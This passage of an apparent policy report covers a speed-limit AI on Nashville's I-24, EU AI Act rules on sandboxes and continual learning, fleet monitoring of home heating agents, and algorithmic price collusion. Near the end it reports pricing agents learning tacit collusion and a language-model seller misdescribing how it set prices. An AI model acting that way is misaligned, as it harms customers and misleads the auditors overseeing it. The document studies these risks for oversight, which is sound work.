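The rush-hour rows matter more than the daily average, which gives an empty road at 3 a.m. the same weight as a jam. In the eastbound rush hour, the guards replaced nearly one decision in seven even on the standard signs, mostly to bring the limit closer to the traffic's actual speed. All of these figures count a decision as the policy's own even if masking had already removed the option it would otherwise have chosen. A reviewer should ask how often that happened, because the paper doesn't report it.

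CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a notice on a research network's website, reports 70 million decisions and 55 million trips in the first year. It repeats the 98 per cent figure but omits the lower ones.

### Warnings and response times

Zhang and colleagues counted a warning as successful if a sign showed a driver 30 mph and the driver then slowed to below 30 before the next sign. The success rate was 98.0 per cent according to the radar data that the agents use, but 88.6 per cent according to 276 roadside cameras, which track individual vehicles along four miles of the road. The radar averages out short, sharp slowdowns, so neither the agents nor an evaluation based on the same radar can detect them. On the invented street, a reviewer should likewise measure the load on the line directly rather than rely on adding up the agents' reports.

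Checked against the cameras, the older program had a success rate of 74.4 per cent. It missed 25.6 per cent of warnings, compared with 11.4 per cent for the learned policy. Both rarely gave false warnings. The comparison covers 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, with the older program running in open loop. When the team fed camera data to the learned policy, its success rate rose to 94.0 per cent, which left 6.0 per cent of warnings missed. Better sensors would therefore remove almost half of the remaining misses without any change to the policy.

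The policy also responded to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older program and more than nine minutes for the traffic centre's own reports. The team marked the start of each event by hand on charts of the radar data, so these times exclude any delay before the radar registered a slowdown. Some staff at the traffic centre now treat an unexpected change in the speed limit as an alarm and point a camera at the spot.

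### What the crash figures can show

The best-known results are a 26 per cent fall in crashes and a 50 per cent fall in secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash. Zhang and colleagues compared the years before and after 20 June 2023, when the signs went live. For the year before, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active, showing a speed limit below the normal maximum.

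| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26 per cent figure does not appear in the paper's crash table. It is presumably the sum of the 14 and 12 per cent figures, which assumes that crashes would have risen by 12 per cent everywhere without the signs. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent.

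The learned policy can't have caused most of this anyway, because it controlled the signs for only the last 15 weeks of the "after" year. In the signs' first two months, crashes had already fallen to 204, from 272 in the same period of 2022, according to slides from the Tennessee Department of Transportation (2023). Variable speed limits have also had good results elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) attributes a 22 per cent fall in the rate of fatal and injury crashes to a system in Virginia.

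Chance could also explain the 14 per cent fall in crashes. The monthly rates imply about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next. If crashes are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a 29 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. The drop in secondary crashes is too large for chance alone to explain.

The split between active and inactive signs may also be unreliable. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a state-funded University of Tennessee study, found that the old radar data could not fully represent traffic before the signs. The table shows a fall in one row, a rise in the other and no change in the total, as it would if the algorithm had wrongly marked some of the earlier crashes as "active".

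Other evidence favours the system. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) reports that crashes over the same period rose by about 19 per cent on one nearby motorway and 9 per cent on another. Camera footage also showed that 36 per cent of crashes were missing from both official databases. The traffic centre now detects more of these crashes, which would inflate the later figures.

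The same report is the only source that separates the learned policy from what came before it. It compares each phase with the average for the same dates in two earlier years.

| Phase | All primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Signs alone, June to September 2023 | 448 to 369 (−18%) | 198 to 164 (−17%) |
| Software with fixed rules, September 2023 to February 2024 | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 359 to 359 (0%) |
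| Learned policy, March to December 2024 | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) | 662 to 510 (−23%) |

The last row is the best evidence that the learned policy improved safety, since rear-end crashes are the kind that earlier warnings should prevent. But the signs did about as well in their first summer, when they ran without the policy, so the season or some other change on the road may explain part of the difference.

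In the learned phase, serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 and fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, but these counts are too small to interpret. The Tennessee Department of Transportation reports that the cost of crashes rose by 14 per cent in the same phase and attributes the increase to serious injuries. This is hard to reconcile with the department's own cost figures, under which three more serious injuries add $3.8 million and one fewer death saves $13.2 million.

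Gu and Han found smaller benefits from the signs as a whole. Secondary crashes fell by 13.8 per cent, not 50, and rear-end crashes by 14.0 per cent. They estimated a return of $1.13 for each dollar spent, compared with the department's $4.98, partly because they assumed a shorter life and a higher discount rate. They also found that congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, and that drivers in the fast lane often ignore the signs. Outside consultants and contractors hold much of the data, which made it hard to obtain for an impartial evaluation. A buyer could avoid that problem by including evaluators' access to the data in the contract.

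Both sets of figures still appear in U.S. Department of Transportation summaries. On 27 July 2026, the department's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) repeated the figure of a 50 per cent fall in secondary crashes. A day later, its *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) gave 13.8 per cent for the same road. The later summary also gives 18.1 per cent as the fall in all crashes, but Gu and Han reported that figure only for suspected serious injuries.

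The state could have run a fairer test by alternating the learned policy and the older program in randomly chosen weeks. It did not want to switch the system off and deprive drivers of its benefits, but this test would have kept the signs working throughout. Detecting a 14 per cent difference in crashes with active signs would still require running each controller for about 40 months, at the usual 80 per cent statistical power. Crashes are too rare to guide a decision in the first year, so warning accuracy is a more useful early measure.

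### Why this was an easier case

One public body owns the gantries, sets the rules and can stop every agent. All the agents run the same policy, so they never interact with anyone else's software. They choose from five speed limits, which a traffic engineer can check quickly, and they don't infer what drivers want. The step that corrects single high readings needs every sign's limit at once, so the deployed system is less decentralised than its agents.

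Neither paper mentions learning on the road, which suggests that the policy is frozen between releases, but the Tennessee Department of Transportation describes the system as "now learning from real-world scenarios". An approver would have to find out which is true. The road is also due to change, as WTVF's *TDOT confirms I-24 design shift as DriveTN eyes Choice Lanes* (2026) reports plans for two toll lanes in each direction, due to open in 2034 and 2035.

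The stages would work on the invented street, but adding homes gradually could mislead the supplier. The line carries 100 kW with 50 homes live and 200 kW with 100, so both stages look safe, but the 126th home overloads it. While the first homes are live, the supplier should run the remaining ones in open loop and add their recorded plans to the measured load. That total would show the overload while the real line still had ample spare capacity.

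### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

EU law does not cover the Nashville system, but a European road authority that copied it would have to make its staged release comply with Articles 57 to 61 of the EU AI Act. These articles let a developer test a high-risk system on real people before it meets all the high-risk requirements.

One way is a regulatory sandbox, in which the developer agrees a plan with a national authority that supervises the trial for a limited time and can stop it. A developer who follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, but is still liable for any harm. The developer can later use the authority's exit report as evidence that the system complies. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by August 2027, a deadline that the July 2026 amendment postponed by a year.

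A provider can also test outside a sandbox under Article 60. It sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, and if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. Article 60 originally covered the uses listed in Annex III, and the amendment extended it to AI in some regulated products. The table shows how three of the article's conditions apply to both cases.

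| Condition | Motorway speed limits | Invented home agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time | Nobody could collect it from every driver | Households can sign, but a lodger or the clinic might not be asked |
| The test lasts up to six months, with a possible extension of six | Long enough for Nashville's open-loop trial and first months of live use | Long enough for about one winter |
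| People can reverse or disregard the system's decisions | A sign can change in 30 seconds, but a crash is permanent | A household can override its heater, but not undo a power cut |

Consent is the main obstacle for a road authority. The Act defines the subjects of a test as people who participate in it, and it is unclear whether that includes everyone who drives under a sign. If it does, a closed-loop trial outside a sandbox is practically impossible, because the only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement. A sandbox is more promising, since the authority and the developer agree on safeguards for that trial. An open-loop trial largely avoids the problem because its decisions don't reach any driver.

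The home agents are probably not high-risk, so Article 60 would not bind their supplier, but its conditions are a sensible model for a voluntary trial. The time limit needs care because a test that starts in April could use up its first six months before the heating season begins, and even a full year might include few of the very cold evenings that matter most.

Operators can reverse a release only if they have something to go back to. In Nashville, the older program was still running in the background in June 2024, three months after the learned policy took over, so it could probably have resumed control quickly. On the street, the supplier could return each home to its old heating schedule, varying the start times as it would for a mass withdrawal.

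Article 59 lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, if the system serves a substantial public interest in an area such as energy sustainability or transport safety. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used. A supplier could use old thermostat records to run the home agents in open loop, but it would need another legal basis before those records influenced anyone's heating.

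## Monitoring the agents and approving what they learn after release

Once the agents' decisions take effect, the approver has to decide whether the agents may keep learning. In Nashville, the policy apparently changed only through numbered releases. Some researchers think that is the wrong default.

### The case for learning in use

*Position* argues that a deployed agent should never stop learning if its world is too complex to master in training and it still receives a reliable signal of how well it is doing. Conditions drift away from training for four reasons: the agent's actions change its surroundings, the surroundings also change on their own, people revise the goals, and situations arise that the finite training did not include. All four could happen on the invented street: households get used to cooler rooms, insulation gets wet, a new tariff changes which hours are cheap, and one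 winter is colder than any in the simulator.

In the paper's own experiment, an agent had to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there for 250,000 steps. One version learned throughout, while frozen copies saved every 30,000 steps attempted the same task. The later copies did as well as the learner when the pendulum's joint didn't rust, but failed when it did because they had never learned to push hard enough.

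Some commercial systems also learn after release. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, handles over 400 million requests a day and retrains on programmers' reactions. After one update, it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. In 2021 the ride company Lyft introduced a system for matching drivers to passengers that learns as it runs. It brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened waits.

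*Position* also answers the safety objection to continued learning, arguing that a frozen policy either gets worse or needs a person to intervene, and that both carry risks.

These examples don't involve separately owned agents that all learn at once. The argument also holds only if the learning signal covers everything important. A home agent receives steady evidence about comfort and bills but none about the line's load, so further learning could improve comfort and lower bills while making an overload more likely.

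### The case for freezing

An approval covers only the tested system. For a group of agents, that system is a particular combination of policies, and updating any one agent creates a new combination. If each of the 200 home agents updates once a week at its own time, the street has a new combination every 50 minutes on average. Nobody could repeat the joint tests and review the results that often.

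Freezing also makes faults easier to trace. If the load rises while every policy is frozen, the cause must be a change in something other than the policies, such as the weather, the number of homes or the households' settings. And freezing prevents separately owned agents from learning harmful coordination after the last test.

The case for freezing the policy is stronger for the street, because the agents can't measure the most important harm. But the approval should expire, perhaps after each heating season, so that somebody has to check whether the tests still match conditions on the street.

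### Versions, bounds and waves

Several arrangements fall between a permanent freeze and unrestricted learning, and a supplier can combine them.

One option is to train offline and release each update as a numbered version. The agents in use stay frozen and record what happens. The developer trains a candidate on those records, repeats the joint tests with old and new versions mixed, runs the candidate in open loop, and then releases it. Cursor Tab, a leading example of continual learning, does something similar through a rapid series of releases, with 1.5 to 2 hours between releasing a model and collecting the data for the next. *Position* nevertheless recommends treating saved models as "evolving rather than versioned", which could leave an operator without a definite version to restore. Its advice to keep a fallback policy is more useful here.

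Another arrangement lets agents learn within fixed bounds. On the street, an agent's estimate of a household's preferred temperature might move by at most 0.5°C a week, and never more than 2°C from a value the household has confirmed. Bounds on each agent don't necessarily protect the group, so at least one bound has to apply to the total load. Suppose 100 homes heat for an hour from 1 a.m. and 100 from 2 a.m., and each agent may shift its start by up to 30 minutes. If they all move to 1.30 a.m., the line carries 400 kW even though every agent is within its bound.

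Updates can also go out in waves. The line carries 200 kW in the busiest hour and its limit is 250 kW, so it has room for another 25 agents. A wave of 25 homes therefore can't overload it, even if they all move into that hour, provided that no other homes move at the same time. Updating the whole street takes eight waves, or eight weeks with a week of observation after each. The developer should first test the seven mixtures of old and new versions that will occur along the way.

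| Arrangement | What to log | Who approves | How to roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered versions | Training data, test results, and the version running in each home | The supplier, plus the network operator if the load pattern could change | Reinstall the last approved version, in waves |
| Fixed bounds | Each learned value, the choices behind it, and every time it reaches a bound | The supplier and network operator approve the bounds, not each change | Restore a saved set of values or the households' confirmed settings |
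| Waves | Which homes changed and when, with the line's load before and after | A named person at the supplier, before each wave | Undo the waves in reverse order, measuring the load after each |

In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose changing the safety check more often than the policy. In their design, one component proposes an action, a separate evaluator scores its safety, and an enforcement rule allows or blocks it. The rule also blocks an action if the evaluator is too uncertain or if auditors have examined too few similar cases. When a new fault appears, engineers patch the evaluator, which is usually quicker than retraining and reapproving the policy.

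Each patch has a version number and a digital signature, passes tests for old faults, and goes to part of the fleet first. Operators can withdraw it within a set time. The design also blocks unauthorised rollbacks to older versions, which an attacker could use to bring back a known weakness. The street's supplier should therefore prepare an authorised rollback in advance.

Malomgré and Simoens warn that faults often come from mismatched versions, such as a new policy running with an old evaluator. Even a correct patch can cause trouble on the street. A new guard that delays 50 homes by an hour moves 100 kW into the next hour, so a change to the guard also needs a joint test.

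### Why restoring one agent may not restore the group

Suppose the invented street heats in two shifts, with 100 homes on the east side at 1 a.m. and 100 on the west side at 2 a.m. The agents now have voltage sensors and learn to avoid hours when the line is busy. The supplier updates the east side ten homes at a time, and the new version tends to heat at 2 a.m. Each batch raises the 2 a.m. load to 220 kW until ten west-side agents learn to move to 1 a.m. After ten batches, the two sides have swapped shifts without the load passing 220 kW.

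The supplier then finds that the new version leaves bedrooms too cold, and returns all the east-side homes to the old one. Those homes go back to heating at 1 a.m., when the west-side homes now heat too, and the line carries 400 kW. The restored version is the same one that passed the tests, but the other agents have changed since then.

To avoid this, the supplier should save the whole group's state at one moment, including policies, learned values and guard versions, and restore all of it together. If two companies supply the street, neither can do this alone, so their agreements with the network operator should cover rollback. Even restoring everything wouldn't undo changes in the households' habits.

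The safest fallback is a schedule that doesn't depend on what other agents have learned. For instance, assigning the homes evenly to four fixed starting hours would put 100 kW on the line in each of those hours. The supplier should practise switching to this schedule on a mild night, moving the homes one group at a time.

### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on learning after release apply only to high-risk systems. They would probably cover the European motorway speed controller from December 2027, but not the home agents.

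Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The provider of a system that keeps learning must eliminate the risk that biased outputs distort those inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain. A speed controller could create such a loop by lowering the limit on a clear stretch of road, recording slower traffic there, and learning that the stretch needs a low limit. To guard against this, the provider could mark the readings that followed the controller's own decisions and test each new version on traffic recorded under a different controller.

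The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this means a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed these changes in advance. The July 2026 amendment did not change this exception.

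A usable plan would therefore state which parts of the controller can change, by how much, on what data, and which tests must still pass. "The controller will continue to improve" would be too vague. According to Schnurr, learning that goes beyond the limits in the original risk assessment could create new risks and fall outside the exception.

The speed controller's provider, which assesses its own product, would write this plan and decide whether later changes fit within it. Schnurr notes that a provider can choose how broadly to define its first assessment. An authority buying the controller should therefore require in the contract that the plan have the authority's approval.

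Schnurr's hospital example shows that the exception can miss changes in how systems work together. One company's software rates patients' surgical risk, and another's uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company releases an update that its plan allows and that makes ratings for elderly patients more accurate. The alarm system itself is unchanged, but it now receives ratings unlike those in its tests and may perform worse. This can happen without either system undergoing a substantial modification.

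Small updates can also add up. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor changes amounts to a substantial one, but would otherwise exempt routine updates from the regime to avoid discouraging improvements. The Centre on Regulation in Europe published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules for updates. The periodic check still seems worthwhile, because on the street, five updates that each add 20 kW to the same hour would together use up 100 kW of capacity.

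The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest to covering the agents as a group. It requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and, "where relevant", to include interaction with other AI systems in the analysis. The European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this to other devices and software, so the analysis would cover a rival's simple timer as well as its learning agent. But neither provision requires the rival to hand over its logs, so the provider may have to rely on shared measurements, such as the load on a line.

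The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. An approver shouldn't wait for these documents, because a provider can't recover records that its system didn't keep.

### Approving changes in advance in medicine and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already has a way to approve changes before manufacturers make them. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

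Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer should describe each change, provide a protocol for making it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, retraining, performance tests and release procedure, with pass marks fixed in advance. A change that misses its pass mark isn't released. The manufacturer also has to state whether a change will be the same on every device or tailored to each device's site or patients.

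That last distinction suits the street, where a new scheduling policy would go to every home but a learned comfort temperature would differ between homes. A plan for the street could allow weekly comfort updates within the 2°C bound but require a joint test before any new policy. One clear advantage of the FDA's method over self-assessment is that an outside regulator reviews the plan. But the FDA's plans are for individual devices, so the street would still need the supplier's agreement with the network operator.

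Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that train offline and are frozen at approval, and excludes learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats assuring the safety of each as a separate problem. Operators can still collect data in flight for the next version, but that version is a design change and needs approval before it flies.

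In European aviation, who approves a design change also depends on the size of the change. A company with the right authorisation can approve minor changes itself, while major ones generally go to the agency. On the street, the supplier could likewise approve a clearer app screen, but the network operator would have to agree to any change that could shift the load.

### Group measures and alarm levels

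Monitoring, like testing, has to cover the whole group as well as each home. These measures describe the group:

- **Total load**, both as measured on the line and as planned for the next day. The planned total gives operators several hours to act.
- **Similarity of actions**, which shows whether the agents are converging on the same hours.
- **Guard interventions**, as a share of decisions, with a separate figure for busy hours, as in Nashville.
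- **Input drift**, meaning how far current weather, prices and sensor readings differ from those in the tests.

Similarity can reveal a problem while the load is still low. Let p_h be the share of heating homes that start in hour h, and define

C = sum over all hours of p_h²

C is 1 if every home starts in the same hour and 0.25 if they spread evenly over four hours. The largest share of homes starting in any one hour lies between C and √C. If all 200 homes heat for one hour each, the peak load therefore lies between 400C and 400√C kilowatts. An overload is impossible while C is below about 0.39 and certain once C passes 0.625.

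On a mild night, 50 homes might all heat at 1 a.m. and draw only 100 kW, well within the limit. But C would be 1, a warning that the street could reach 400 kW when every home needs heat. That would happen only if the other 150 agents behaved the same way, which is likely if they run the same policy.

The table gives possible alarm levels for an invented fleet that normally spreads its heating over four hours.

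| Measure | Normal on a cold night | Pause all updates | Freeze learning and start the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured or planned load | 100 kW | 200 kW | 225 kW |
| Similarity, C | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.625 |
| Decisions changed by the guard | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Input drift | Within the tested range | 3 of the last 30 evenings among the most extreme 1% in the tests | Colder than any tested evening |

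The load and similarity levels follow from the line's limit. The guard and drift levels are starting points, which the supplier should adjust after checking how often they would have raised an alarm in the simulated evenings. Emergency stops need separate triggers because a line can overload faster than a person can review a chart.

Each agent also needs its own checks. If the learned temperature moves 1°C from the household's confirmed setting, the app could prompt the household to confirm the change, and the bound would stop it at 2°C. If the learned temperatures in 40 homes drift in the same direction within a month, a faulty update is a more likely cause than 40 households independently changing their preferences.

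Fixed levels can miss a slow change, so operators can add a running total, known as a CUSUM test:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + load − normal load − allowance)

If the normal peak is 100 kW and the allowance is 5 kW, a rise to 115 kW adds 10 kW to the running total each night. The total passes an alarm threshold of 40 kW on the fifth night, although the load is still far below 200 kW.

### A simulated test of group monitoring

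*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) reports the most extensive simulation of such a system. The software logs agents' actions, runs CUSUM tests on group measures, estimates which agents are responsible for a problem, and penalises those agents or patches their policies. The proposed group measures include inequality of rewards, similarity of actions, and demand above capacity.

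Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations of two games. In one, agents shared a limited resource, and in the other they decided how much to contribute to a common fund. The runs covered 324 combinations of conditions, with 10, 50 or 100 agents and up to 10 per cent of them behaving maliciously. The monitored agents broke the rules less often than ordinary learning agents in 96 per cent of the combinations. The median reduction was 11.9 per cent, and total welfare hardly changed.

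The table shows the share of rule-breaking actions in the resource game under standard conditions, without malicious agents.

| Agents | Ordinary learning | With monitoring | With a fixed guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 41.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 75.4% | 62.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 63.4% | 0% |

A fixed guard that limited unsafe actions did better on every outcome. It prevented all violations by design and produced higher welfare and less inequality. The monitoring system's advantage over ordinary learning shrank to 1.5 per cent with 500 agents. However, the guard doesn't show who caused a problem, and it works only where somebody can write the rule in advance.

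Almost all the benefit came from patching policies. With 50 agents, detection alone or penalties alone left violations at 75.4 per cent, the same as with no monitoring. Alqithami nevertheless concludes that penalties are sufficient, citing a theorem that caps the long-run share of violations at αH/(λH − g), where α is the target alarm rate, H is the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ is its size per step and g is the most a rule-breaker can gain. With the paper's values of α = 0.05 and H = 25, the cap is below 100 per cent only if λH exceeds g by more than 1.25, so the theorem does not limit violations when the total penalty is only slightly larger than the gain.

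The software also raises the alarm threshold when alarms are more frequent than the target rate and lowers it when they are less frequent, which would be unsafe on the street. With a target of 5 per cent of hourly readings, operators would get more than one alarm a day even if nothing was wrong. During a real and lasting problem, the threshold would rise until alarms became rare again. The line's alarm level shouldn't change with the number of alarms, because the line's capacity doesn't.

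The first alarm came a median of 71 steps after malicious agents appeared. That would be about three days if the street's monitor took a reading every hour, but over two months if it took one each evening.

The proposed release procedure has similar gaps. A new monitor first runs beside the live system for 48 hours, and software withdraws it if responses take more than 100 milliseconds or throughput falls by more than 2 per cent. This tests the monitor's speed, but 48 hours on the street would include only two nights of heating. Three separate alarms within five minutes freeze learning across the whole group and call in a human operator. The freeze ends automatically once the violation rate falls below its seven-day average, so after a very bad week learning could resume while violations were still common. On the street, a named person should have to check the line's load and approve the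 restart.

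## Detecting harmful coordination between separately owned agents

If rival companies own the agents, there may be nobody who can monitor them as a group, and the agents may learn to stop competing. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without any agreement or communication. The best evidence comes from pricing software, because shops and petrol stations already use it against their rivals and economists can calculate what a competitive price would be.

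### A price game with two sellers

Suppose two invented shops sell similar products that cost them €1.00 each. A shop's share of the potential customers depends on both prices:

share of A = exp((2 − price A)/0.25) / (1 + exp((2 − price A)/0.25) + exp((2 − price B)/0.25))

The 1 in the denominator represents people who buy nothing. This market is the standard one in research on the subject. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the market's competitive price as 1.47 and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit as 1.93. The table gives the profit per 1,000 potential customers, in euros.

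| Situation | Price A | Price B | Profit A | Profit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the high price | 1.93 | 1.93 | 338 | 338 |
| A undercuts | 1.66 | 1.93 | 412 | 200 |
| Price war | 1.47 | 1.47 | 223 | 223 |

Undercutting earns shop A an extra 74 for one round. If B retaliates and both shops charge 1.47 for even the next round, A loses 115 compared with having left its price alone. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay against a rival that reliably retaliates, and the shops can learn this from their own sales without communicating.

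Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, can discover such a pattern by trial and error. The program keeps a table with one value for each combination of last round's prices and its own next price. After each round it updates the value it has just tested:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how heavily it weights later profits. Because the table includes the rival's last price, the program can learn one response to a rival that held its price and another to a rival that cut it.

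### Simulated sellers that learned to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in this market, with 15 possible prices. They ran 1,000 simulated sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. The programs' profits ended up between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit at the joint maximum. In the invented shops, a score of 0.85 would be a profit of about 320.

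High prices alone don't show that the pricing programs had learned to retaliate, so Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The profit score, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level, fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

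### Objections to the simulations

The most obvious problem is that the programs take so long to settle. At the midpoint of the settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms could train the programs offline before using them. But den Boer and colleagues cite work in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a new market, much as the Hanabi agents failed with unfamiliar partners.

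The profit score also leaves out everything the programs earn while learning. The simulated sellers discount profits by 5 per cent a round, so a profit 100 rounds away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. A firm that discounted profits this heavily would have no reason to wait for the collusion to begin. Den Boer and colleagues show that Q-learning can do much worse than a simple alternative, so a real business would be unlikely to choose it.

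They also dispute the evidence of retaliation. In a version with only two prices, they found that programs often failed to learn collusive strategies, and that strategies without reward or punishment could produce the same dip and recovery in prices after a forced price cut. An auditor who sees that pattern in a real market should treat it as a reason to investigate further.

Programs may also reach results that look collusive because they explore too little to find more competitive options. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest this explanation for their simulated programs trading stored electricity, which quickly reached such results. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that learners sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible, and call this "spurious" collusion. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless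 Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that programs with no memory of past prices should eventually reach the competitive price if they explore enough. However, the time this takes grows extremely fast as the programs put more weight on future profits, so customers might never benefit.

Firms may not want their programs to explore enough. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), firms choose how much their programs explore, which weakens collusion but never removes it.

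An overcharge harms customers equally whether it comes from retaliation or from poor learning, but the remedy depends on the cause. More experimentation should fix poor learning but may not stop programs that have learned to punish price cuts.

### German petrol stations

The objection about speed doesn't apply to real markets, since the prices are what people paid. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. The four signs were more price changes per day, faster responses to rivals, and different reactions to oil prices and to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations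 met this test.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example because they have better managers. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used adoption across the station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt, on the theory that headquarters often subsidise new technology. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, report the results in an article of the same name:

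- Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average.
- The effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors than for those without.
- In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did.

An earlier working paper by Assad estimated that margins rose 9 per cent at stations with competitors and 28 per cent where both stations in a pair adopted the software, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the published study, margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted it. This is hard to explain if the software only helps each station understand its own customers.

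The causal claim still depends on the brand's decision affecting margins only through the software. If a headquarters introduced the software along with a new pricing strategy, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of the strategy. The data also can't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program, in which case a shared supplier could coordinate them directly. High margins don't require collusion, either. MacKay (2022) argues in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that ordinary features of pricing algorithms can push prices above the competitive level without it.

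The stations' behaviour hints at coordination, though. In markets where all of them adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Immediate matching removes most of the gain from undercutting, as retaliation does in the invented price game.

### What rivals can see, and when they move

Most simulations make sellers change their prices at the same time or take turns. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learning programs each change their price at random times. They varied the probability q, from 0 to 1, that when one program changed its price, the other did so at the same moment.

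Programs with no memory of prices colluded only when q was high, as did programs that knew only the rival's average price since their own last move. Programs that could see the rival's current price colluded at almost any q. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that random update times can reduce collusion, and that concerns about collusion may be exaggerated where sellers can't easily see each other's current prices.

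Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001, and most academic studies find that this led to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany, by contrast, publishes live station prices without synchronising the changes, and one study found that this helped competition. But live prices also let sellers' pricing software watch rivals, so publishing them could help drivers at first and sellers later.

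Limiting access to price data can weaken competition if only one seller loses it. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studied a petrol market in which competition weakened after a legal settlement left one company without detailed, frequent data on rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. A company that can't see its rivals' price cuts can't respond to them quickly, so it commits to its own price, and the others can plan around that. An authority that limits access to data should therefore consider doing so for every seller, and measure margins before and after.

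### Language models as sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models avoid the long training that made Q-learning impractical and can work from ordinary written instructions in many different markets. Because they don't need 850,000 rounds of practice, the objection about speed is much less reassuring than it once was.

Language models also explain their decisions in words. Auditors may find useful leads in these explanations, but an explanation with no sign of collusion doesn't show that the price is competitive. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models as sellers in groups of two and three. They checked separately whether each model's written reasoning matched the factors that drove its prices and whether it reported its intentions accurately. The most collusive model openly stated its cooperative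 aim but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model that described its reasoning most accurately still charged more than the competitive price.

Real sellers are also less alike than simulated ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that companies use different models, instructions and data, and update them at different times, while most studies pit near-identical agents against each other. It is still unsettled whether these differences prevent collusion, and in a simulation described below, pairing different models had little effect.

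### What an auditor can test without the source code

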